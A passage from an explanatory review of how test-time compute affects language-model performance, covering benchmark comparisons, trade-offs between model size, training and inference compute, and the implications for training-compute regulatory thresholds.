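McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten independent runs that each got a tenth of it. A task counted as solved if any of the ten runs solved it.

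| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Gain from splitting | Correlation of gain with release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | −0.73 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | −0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | −0.47 |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | −0.47 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | −0.33 |

On every benchmark, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. Three of the four newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. With only six models, no single correlation is strong evidence. Even if there were no trend, a correlation as strong as the largest one, −0.73, would arise in one direction or the other about 6% of the time. The agreement across the five benchmarks is more persuasive, but the results are not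 independent because they all come from the same six models.

Ceiling effects probably explain part of the decline, since newer models leave fewer tasks unsolved. Reinforcement learning may contribute too, because it often reduces the gain from separate attempts.

This result is consistent with the steeper curves. Both options use the same total number of tokens, so the comparison shows which way of using them works better, not how much they help overall. If a newer agent makes good use of its ninth million tokens on one attempt, it loses more when its budget is split into ten runs of 1 million.

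The large gain on HealthBench also needs a caveat, because a language model graded the answers and its scores differed from those of two stronger judges by more than 0.2 in about a third of cases. A score of 0.38 was enough to pass. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because scores were too high about as often as they were too low. That would be true of an average, but here one passing score among ten runs is enough, so a score that is too low in one run doesn't offset one that is too high in another. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so the gain there is more trustworthy.

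Letting models submit again within a run raised the average score on all five benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath and up to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models tended to gain less from this on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, the correlation between how new a model was and how much it gained was −0.47 without feedback and −0.07 with it. Newer models gained somewhat more on HealthBench, and the other two benchmarks showed no consistent trend.

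The gain from resubmission doesn't include the benefit of work done before the first answer. An agent that tests and rewrites its program for 3 million tokens before submitting has used a lot of test-time compute, but it may gain nothing from a second submission. Newer models may gain less from resubmission because they do more of their checking before they first submit.

All of these results come from one agent design. A different design might help an older model more, for example by signaling when to abandon an approach, which could narrow the gap between releases.

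### Longer tasks at larger budgets

AISI's companion post, *More compute, more capability*, concludes more firmly that newer models benefit disproportionately from extra compute. Three of its charts are illustrations rather than measurements, including the two that most directly show a growing lead for newer models. The measured evidence comes from AISI's cybersecurity challenges and uses the *80% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with 80% probability.

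| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Increase in hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 3.3 | 6 |
| The current frontier | 2 hours | 14 hours | 12 | 7 |

The larger budget adds nearly four times as many hours to the frontier model's time horizon as to the other model's, but the two horizons grow by almost the same ratio. The ratio is arguably the fairer measure, since researchers usually track time horizons by how quickly they double.

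AISI's fitted trend is stronger evidence. For frontier models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by the same number, horizons would double equally fast at both budgets. By this estimate, newer models gain more even in proportion to their horizons at the smaller budget.

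AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at 2.5 million tokens double every 4.7 months. If that rate held over the past year, a trend 60% steeper at 50 million tokens would mean a doubling roughly every 2.9 months, and the ratio of the 50-million-token horizon to the 2.5-million-token horizon would nearly triple in a year.

The two examples in the table show much less widening. From the recent model to the frontier, the horizon grows 3-fold at the small budget and 3.5-fold at the large one. That is 1.6 versus 1.8 doublings, so growth is only about 14% faster at the large budget. The examples don't refute the 60% figure, because the horizons are rounded and one model can lie well off the trend. But the exact size of the trend is uncertain, because it is fitted to one year of frontier models and so depends on few releases.

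Newer agents gain more partly because they can do longer tasks, which need more tokens. AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks needed millions, and week-long tasks needed billions. A budget of 2.5 million tokens therefore holds back a model that could otherwise do day-long tasks but has little effect on one that can only do ten-minute tasks. As a result, tests with small budgets hide progress among the most capable models.

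Longer tasks seem to be harder for reasons besides token limits, such as the accumulation of errors. In AISI's data, the tokens a task needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human takes, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. Twenty times as many tokens should therefore be enough for tasks 20 to 70 times as long, but the horizons grew only 6- or 7-fold. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set, even though they improved on average.

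### Does the plateau keep moving?

The AI researcher Noam Brown argues that language models' performance depends increasingly on test-time compute as they become more capable. In the abstract of his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposes that evaluators publish performance at a range of budgets instead of a single number. If he is right, performance levels off at larger budgets as models improve, and a budget that was ample for last year's models may cut off this year's before they reach that point.

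Similarly, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, says that a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if performance reliably levels off at a fairly low cost, but becomes less useful when scores keep rising at high spending.

A broader comparison of models supports the finding that newer models plateau at larger token budgets, but not that their scores rise faster before then. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, groups models by the half-year of their release and plots their benchmark scores against the tokens they used. On most benchmarks, newer models' scores peaked at higher token counts. The rate at which scores rose with each extra token showed no consistent trend over time, and on the AIME mathematics problems it fell.

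These slopes compare different models that used different numbers of tokens, whereas AISI gave the same model more tokens. A model that uses few tokens may also be weaker for other reasons, which would distort the slope. Most of the benchmarks in this comparison also have questions that don't need an agent, and newer models score close to the maximum on some of them. Gains could therefore still be steeper on long agent tasks, but these results are a reason not to assume that every benchmark will show steeper gains.

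*EdgeBench* (2026) measures the gain more directly, by recording how much an agent's results improve over two hours of work. On 18 tasks, this improvement grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Later models also turned a larger share of their submissions into new best results, so more frequent submissions did not explain the trend. This is good evidence that newer agents make better use of feedback. However, the budget was set in time, so a model that generates tokens faster could have used more compute.

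Even strong agents gain less and less as a single run gets longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems. The problems, which included speeding up code for graphics processors and packing shapes tightly, have no known best solution, so an agent can always improve in principle.

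Liu and colleagues rated the best solution at each budget in Elo. They compared the gains with those from independent attempts, which always add 400 Elo per tenfold increase, as in the toy model for Hex. Several agents at first gained more than 400 Elo per tenfold increase in tokens, because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all four agents were gaining less than 400 in the combined results.

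An agent may therefore do better to start again than to continue. On one packing problem, the gains of an agent built on Kimi K2.7 fell below the 400-Elo line after 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues then compared ways of dividing 100 million tokens into sessions. Three separate sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo (an expected score of 82%) and beat ten short sessions by 355 Elo. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit early to an approach, which becomes harder to abandon as the agent's history grows.

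In programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, by contrast, the best human contestants tended to gain more from each doubling of their working time than from the one before.

This experiment shows that an agent can keep improving up to 100 million tokens while using them inefficiently. It doesn't compare older and newer releases, so it can't show whether newer agents' gains slow at larger token budgets than older agents' gains did.

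### Rebuilding programs with billions of tokens

Some tasks need budgets larger than AISI's. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an agent must recreate a whole program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation and see some of the tests. The new program must exactly match the original's output on every test, including hidden ones. The 25 target programs range from small utilities to programming-language interpreters.

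Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt for its public leaderboard. One run in an earlier set-up lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but this did not meet the benchmark's strict standard for a solved task.

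The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, succeeding only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. The newer models can evidently use very large budgets to build working software that the older ones could not.

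These scores are weaker evidence about the gain from extra tokens. With a budget too small to write out the program, every model would score zero, so the model that scores highest with a large budget has also gained the most. The newer model might simply be better at programming and lead by as much on tasks that need few tokens. Separating the two explanations would require scores for both generations at several budgets, each large enough to complete at least some of the programs.

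The models may also have seen the original source code during pretraining, since most of the target programs are public. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to have memorized. Memorization therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

### Model size, token prices and release dates

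Comparing models of different sizes from the same period removes some of the differences between generations. Vaughan (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models wrote programs in two obscure languages, with limits on testing their code that ranged from 3 tests to no limit. Opus 4.6, the largest model, improved steadily with more tests in both languages. Sonnet 4.6 improved in one but levelled off in the other, and Haiku 4.5 scored near the minimum at every budget. The stronger models gained more, as one would expect when the weakest can't use feedback.

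The two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them on the same day and used about nine times as much training compute for the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's score rose about five times as fast per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. More training compute can therefore raise the gain from extra tokens even when models are released at the same time, but not on every task.

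When a budget is set in dollars, the results also depend on the price of tokens. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave five models between $1 and $50 for each of 160 accounting tasks. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the grading criteria with $1 and 55.2% with $50, a gain of 43 points. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% with $1 and gained only 5 points with $50.

At the $1 limit, Fable 5 was the weaker system, mainly because its tokens are expensive and it uses many of them. It scored zero on 39% of the tasks at that budget. Benchek and colleagues found that the larger budget helped most where the smaller one had allowed a model very few tokens. At the $50 limit, Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per run and Muse Spark spent $5.25, yet their scores differed by less than 4 points.

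## Can test-time compute replace a larger or longer-trained model?

A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so comparing two models at the same number of attempts gives the larger one more compute. Llama-3-8B can write almost nine answers with the compute that Llama-3-70B needs for one of the same length. Someone choosing between them usually wants to know which does better with the same compute.

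Brown and colleagues compared the 8B and 70B models by plotting coverage against the total operations each used to answer. At every budget, the 8B model had higher coverage on the MATH problems, the GSM8K word problems and the formal proofs in MiniF2F. On MATH, it needed 3 to 5 times as many attempts as the 70B model to reach the same coverage, but each attempt used about a ninth of the compute, so it used roughly half the compute in total. On the CodeContests programming problems, the 70B model was almost always the better choice.

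"Large Language Monkeys" also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software issues. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per issue solved 24.0% with GPT-4o, for $39, and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for $51. These are 2024 models and prices. An issue counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed the tests, so a user without such tests would still have to pick one of five proposed fixes.

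### Counting the training run

The Llama comparison leaves out the compute used for training. That makes sense for a user who downloads a finished model, but not for a developer who hasn't yet decided how large a model to train.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, studied the developer's choice. Suppose a model has N parameters, trains on T tokens and will write U tokens of answers over its lifetime. Its total compute is 6NT for training plus 2NU for answering. A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same data, uses M times as much for both. If the developer keeps the small model and multiplies its test-time compute by m instead, the two plans cost the same when

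6NT + m · 2NU = M · (6NT + 2NU).

Solving for m gives

m = M + 3(M − 1) · T/U.

The first term, M, comes from the small model's cheaper tokens. The second is the compute saved on training, spread over all the answers. For a model 14 times larger, the small model can afford these multiples of its ordinary test-time compute:

| Answer tokens per training token (U/T) | Affordable multiple (m) |
|---|---|
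| 0.1 | 404 |
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 1 | 53 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 22 | 16 |

Heavy use therefore leaves less extra compute for each answer. Epoch AI cites an early OpenAI figure of about 36 trillion generated tokens a year, at a time when developers trained models on around 10 trillion. A year of use at that rate gives a ratio of generated to training tokens of 3.6, and a multiple of about 25 for the compute spent on each answer.

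Snell and colleagues tested the ratios 0.16, 0.79 and 22 on 500 MATH problems. They compared a small model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, with a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. The small model used its extra compute either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search with a scoring model that judged each step. The researchers sorted the problems into five groups by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and used the method that worked best for each group.

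On easy and medium problems, the small model with extra compute generally beat the larger one when the ratio was low. At the highest ratio, it kept its advantage only on the easier problems. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little, and the larger model was a better use of compute.

The one-problem formula reproduces this pattern. Suppose the small model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. With a perfect verifier, 16 attempts raise its chance of success to 56%, and 258 make success almost certain. If it solves the problem only once in 1,000 attempts, the same numbers of attempts raise its chance to 1.6% and 23%.

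The comparison favours the small model in some ways. It used the answer key to sort problems by difficulty, and it didn't count the compute for the 2,048 attempts per problem that this sorting required. The small model also needed special training to revise and score answers. The larger model had 14 times the parameters but no extra training data, which may not be the best use of 14 times the training compute.

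The larger model also got no extra test-time compute, so the experiment can't show which model would have gained more from it. It does show that extra attempts could replace a 14-fold increase in size on problems the small model sometimes solved. The exact crossover points are mostly of historical interest, since current reasoning models learn during ordinary training to check and revise their work.

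### Small models without an outside checker

The small models in these comparisons and in Liu and colleagues' search experiments had help from an answer key, a test suite or a trained scoring model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters without such help, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects.

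Each model used four methods at various budgets: majority voting, revision of its own answer, debate between several copies of itself, and a *mixture of agents*. In a mixture of agents, several copies propose answers, copies in later rounds combine and improve them, and one copy writes the final answer.

The 70B model scored 64.3% with a single chain of reasoning. The 8B model stayed below 53% with every method, even when it used more compute than that single chain. At equal estimated running time, it was about 13 points behind the 70B model. The 70B model also improved with extra compute, reaching 71.4% with about 20 times the compute of one chain.

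Wunderlich and colleagues then mixed the two sizes:

| Model writing and improving proposals | Model writing the final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 51.2% |
| 8B | 70B | 52.9% |
| 70B | 8B | 69.6% |
| 70B | 70B | 71.4% |

Using the 70B model instead of the 8B one to write the proposals added about 18 points, but using it to write the final answer added only about 2. A strong final model helped little when the proposals were poor. Adding weak proposals to strong ones could even lower the score. Three 70B proposers in two layers scored 70.1%, while a larger system with three 70B and two 8B proposers scored 67.5%.

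The result is less general than it looks, because Wunderlich and colleagues compressed both models to 4 bits per parameter, which may have harmed the 8B model more. Neither was a reasoning model, and many MMLU-Pro questions probably depend on facts that a small model hasn't learned. Still, the 8B model did much worse relative to the 70B model on MMLU-Pro than on MATH, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

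### How memory changes the cost of a token

The estimate of two operations per parameter for each token works well for short answers, but it leaves out the work of referring back to earlier tokens. For each new token, the chip has to read the *KV cache*, the stored data about all the earlier tokens, from memory. This can take longer than the calculations themselves.

Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include this in their measure of cost. For an answer of L tokens to a short question, their formula is approximately

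cost = 2PL + (r + I) · D · L².

P is the number of parameters, D is the size of the cache per token, and r depends on the model's design. I is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to read one value from memory. Doubling the length of an answer doubles the first term but quadruples the second, because the model writes twice as many tokens and, for each one, looks back over twice as many earlier tokens on average.

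Reading the cache hurts small models most, because their caches are large for their size. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes 8 GB, compared with 3.5 GB for the small model. If reading the cache accounted for nearly all the work of generating an answer, an answer of that length would take the small model almost half as much work as the large one, rather than the fiftieth that their parameter counts suggest.

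Sadhukhan and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME competition problems. They varied either the reasoning length or the number of attempts, with a perfect verifier choosing among the attempts. When they counted only operations, each model size was the best choice at some budget. When they included memory traffic, extra compute was better spent on a larger model up to about 14 billion parameters, and on longer reasoning or more attempts beyond that size. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this change came at about 7 billion parameters.

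These thresholds show the best use of the next unit of compute, not how many points each model gains from the same number of extra tokens. A 4B model could gain more points than a 14B model from another 10,000 tokens, and switching to the 14B model could still be the better use of compute. The thresholds also depend on engineering. Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend *sparse attention*, in which a model reads only part of its cache for each token, because it greatly reduces the resources needed for long reasoning.

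Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, found a similar threshold when the limit was the amount of memory available rather than the time spent reading it. They tested over 1,700 combinations of model size, numerical precision, reasoning length and other settings on the same Qwen3 family. For models whose parameters took up less than about 4.2 GB (the size of a 4B model stored at 8 bits per parameter), extra memory was better used for a larger or more precise model. Above that size, it was better used for longer reasoning, until accuracy stopped rising.

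For example, a 1.7B model with 6,000 tokens of reasoning beat a 0.6B model with 18,000 on the 2025 AIME problems, both at 8 bits. Each needs about 2.6 GB of memory, based on the sizes Kim and colleagues list. The larger model also finished sooner because it wrote a third as many tokens. Majority voting was likewise an efficient use of memory only for models above the threshold.

### When extra attempts are nearly free

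Small models do better when the hardware has calculating capacity to spare. To write a token, a chip must read all the model's parameters from memory, but it can use each parameter for many answers at once. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) estimates the time for one step on a batch of B answers as the larger of two quantities:

- time to read the parameters = bytes per parameter × P / memory speed
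- time to calculate = 2 × B × P / calculating speed

Adding another attempt to a batch takes almost no extra time until the calculations take longer than reading the model's parameters from memory. Wunderlich and colleagues list a calculating speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second and a memory speed of 1,555 GB per second for an NVIDIA A100 chip. At half a byte per parameter, the two times are equal at a batch of about 200 attempts. This estimate leaves out the KV cache, so the real number is lower for long answers.

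A phone that serves one person has room in its batches for extra attempts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025), a 1.5B model generating eight answers at once used less energy than a 3B model generating one, with similar accuracy on mathematics. A busy data centre already fills its batches with requests from other users, so extra attempts displace other work. Sadhukhan and colleagues assume this second situation, which is one reason their results favour larger models.

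Spare hardware is less useful for a single long chain of reasoning, because the model has to write its tokens in order. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) found that spreading a 14B model over four chips instead of one made it only 1.7 times faster, while a 1.5B model became slower.

### Training a small model for longer

Training a model on more data makes it stronger without raising the cost of each answer, so test-time compute has a harder time replacing it. Suppose one model trains on q times as many tokens as another of the same size. The less trained model can then afford

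m = 1 + 3(q − 1) · T/U

times its ordinary test-time compute, where T is its own number of training tokens. With q = 14 and one answer token for every ten training tokens, m is 391, nearly the same as in the comparison with a larger model. With ten answer tokens per training token, it is only about 5, compared with 18 before. A heavily used model therefore has little room to make up for short training with extra attempts.

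Roberts and colleagues worked out how a developer should choose a model's size and amount of training data if users will sample from it repeatedly. Their baseline is the *Chinchilla* rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best single answer from a fixed training budget. Training a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends is called *overtraining*.

They used 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, and tested them on eight simple language tasks. Each model trained within a fixed budget of 6ND operations, for N parameters and D training tokens. Each also had the same budget for answering, so the number of samples was

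k = answering budget / 2N.

Halving the number of parameters therefore doubles both the amount of training data and the number of samples.

The first of their two formulas extends the Chinchilla formula for a model's loss, an error measure that is lower for better models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources, and the other constants are fitted to the data. Without the last term, the developer has to balance more parameters against more data. The last term adds a second disadvantage to making the model larger, because a larger model gets fewer samples. The best model is therefore always smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

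This formula builds in the same gain from sampling for every model. For instance, going from 1 sample to 27 lowers the loss by G · (1 − 27^(−γ)), whatever the values of N and D. A good fit therefore couldn't show whether stronger models gain more from sampling.

The second formula allows an interaction. It uses the Beta model of problem difficulty described earlier, with the same a and b:

coverage = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b).

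Here B is the beta function. Roberts and colleagues let both a and b depend on the loss the Chinchilla formula predicts for the model. Training can then shift the coverage curve or change its slope, so a better-trained model can gain either more or less from extra samples.

Both formulas led to much smaller models and far more training data than the Chinchilla rule, and the difference was larger with the Beta formula. The recommendation therefore doesn't depend on assuming that every model gains equally. It comes largely from the compute needed per sample, which is lower for smaller models and doesn't rise with more training.

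Roberts and colleagues checked this by training 21 overtrained models. With equal budgets for training and for answering, the best of them beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. The table shows coverage on four of them, with the approximate number of samples that each model could afford:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37M parameters, 27 samples) | 27.3% (455M, 2 samples) |
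| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M, 27 samples) | 18.4% (901M, 1 sample) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M, 12 samples) | 5.8% (901M, 1 sample) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2% (37M, 27 samples) | 0.2% (611M, 2 samples) |

By the 6ND formula, the 37M model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or roughly 3,100 per parameter. For models fine-tuned on three of the tasks, the optimal amount of overtraining under the formulas was somewhat lower, though still above the Chinchilla rule. On all three tasks, the best overtrained models' lead over the best Chinchilla-style models, in percentage points, grew after fine-tuning. With one method of fine-tuning, for example, an overtrained 84M model scored 66.8% on SciQ, compared with 57.6% for the best Chinchilla-style model.

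When Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas only to the 85 ordinary models, the average error in predicting the overtrained models was 2.8% for the additive formula and 8.4% for the Beta formula. This difference is not good evidence against an interaction, because the formulas predict different quantities and the Beta formula has more steps where errors can enter.

The main doubt is whether the result holds for current systems. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scores assume a perfect verifier. The tasks also need only short answers, which keep the KV cache small, so the small models avoid the overhead that Sadhukhan and colleagues found in long reasoning. For a model that writes 30,000 tokens per answer, the best size is probably larger than these formulas suggest.

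Developers have moved towards smaller, longer-trained models, mainly to reduce the cost of serving users. Google, for example, trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens, or nearly 900 per parameter. MIRI estimates that the size of released models, as a share of what the Chinchilla rule recommends, has been halving about every 15 months.

### Dividing a total budget

Epoch AI's rule for dividing compute between training and test time depends only on the exchange rate between the two. In its example, a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 at test time. If ten times more training compute makes up for ten times less test-time compute, using 10 units for each gives users the same performance with a total of 20 units instead of 101.

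Epoch AI takes its exchange rates from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which estimated how far each technique could stretch the trade:

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in test-time compute | Effect of a larger model on this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold | None |
| Search in board games | 40-fold | 40-fold | Collapses near perfect play |
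| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | Grows |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold | None |

The last column is relevant to whether stronger models can use more test-time compute. When checking answers takes little compute, test-time compute can replace training compute over a wider range in stronger models. But a board-game program that already plays almost perfectly has nothing to gain. Both estimates predate reasoning models.

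For most of these rates, the best split isn't far from even. If saving a factor of 10 in training takes a factor of x in test-time compute, training should get a share of

log₁₀(x) / (1 + log₁₀(x)).

In Hex, test-time compute must rise 15-fold for each factor of 10 saved in training, and at that rate training gets 54% of the total compute. Training gets the same share at the 14-fold rate that MIRI found on graduate-level science questions, if a token takes the same compute in both models. With repeated sampling, when checking answers takes little compute, the rate is 100-fold and training gets 67%. The rest of the total covers all the answers a model will ever write, so a developer who expects few questions can use far more compute on each.

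Whether the two kinds of compute are complements or substitutes matters less here than one might expect. Suppose a developer has 100 units, and the score in points is

training × test-time / 50.

Ten more units of test-time compute add 10 points to a model with 50 units of training compute and 18 points to one with 90, so training and test-time compute are complements. An even split of a 100-unit budget scores 50 points, while spending 90 units on training and 10 at test time scores 18, so the developer should divide the budget evenly.

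Now suppose the score is

100 · (1 − e^(−(training + 2 × test-time)/100)).

Starting with no extra test-time compute, ten units of it add 11 points to a model with 50 units of training but only 7 to one with 90, so the two are substitutes. An even split scores 78, spending everything on training scores 63, and spending everything on test-time compute scores 86. The developer should put the whole budget into test-time compute, because each unit of it does as much as two units of training. (The formula can't hold all the way to zero training, since an untrained model answers nothing correctly. In practice, the developer would train the smallest model for which the trade still works.)

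But the second result comes from the constant exchange rate of one unit for two, not from substitution itself. If the score again depends on the product of training and test-time compute, but levels off at 100% as coverage does, the two are complements at small budgets and substitutes at large ones. An even split is still best at both, because it always gives the largest product. The developer needs to know how quickly the exchange rate worsens as spending shifts toward one kind of compute. Emadi's review concludes that the evidence supports choosing a split for each task and workload, but doesn't establish one that suits them all.

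### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. If test-time compute can replace training compute, a developer could stay below the threshold and still reach the capabilities the law is meant to cover.

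Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that ten times more test-time compute improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times its ordinary test-time compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At the 14-fold rate from MIRI's science questions, the same jump would take about 3,000 times the compute. (MIRI's post describes this rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts imply about 1.2.)

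The scale of use limits this threat. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations by the Chinchilla rule has about 90 billion parameters, so a thousand-token answer takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. With 10,000 times as much compute, each answer would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and about half a million answers would use as much compute as the training run. A developer couldn't cheaply offer that much compute per answer to millions of users, but someone with a few dangerous questions could afford it.

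The trade may also stop working long before a factor of 10,000. MIRI found that scores levelled off in every period it examined, and that models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. It concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should allow for the capability that test-time compute can add. Its data come mostly from single runs on science and mathematics questions, and don't cover repeated sampling with a checker, where the trade seems to extend furthest.

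For a regulator, whether the gains from test-time compute plateau matters more than which model gains more points. Suppose extra test-time compute raises a model below the training-compute threshold from 20% to 50% on some dangerous task, and a model above it from 40% to 90%. Training and test-time compute are complements here, and the gap between the models has widened from 20 points to 40. But the smaller model now scores higher than the 40% the larger one scored when the regulator first tested it with a small budget.

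Overtraining is another problem for these thresholds. A 90B model trained on 1.8 trillion tokens and a 9B model trained on 18 trillion both take about 10²⁴ operations to train, so the law treats them alike. But the smaller model can write ten times as many answers with the same compute, ignoring the KV cache. If it is nearly as strong in a single attempt, it may be the more capable system when given a lot of test-time compute.

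In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI argues that heavy test-time compute might not stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. MIRI estimates a median fall of about 73-fold a year for one broad set of benchmarks, though the estimates vary widely with the level of capability.

Developers can also use test-time compute to train a new model. They can let an existing model reason at length, keep its best answers and train the new model to produce similar ones without the long reasoning, much as AlphaZero learns from its own searches. Ord notes that the EU rules count this compute towards the threshold but require oversight only once the developer places the model on the European market. A company could therefore use a much stronger model internally without regulators knowing.

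Ord doesn't recommend abandoning the thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute. Ord proposes adding a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained further to use long reasoning, and also proposes regulating models by what they can do when tested with a lot of test-time compute. The AI Act already lets the EU's AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, while SB 53 has no such provision.
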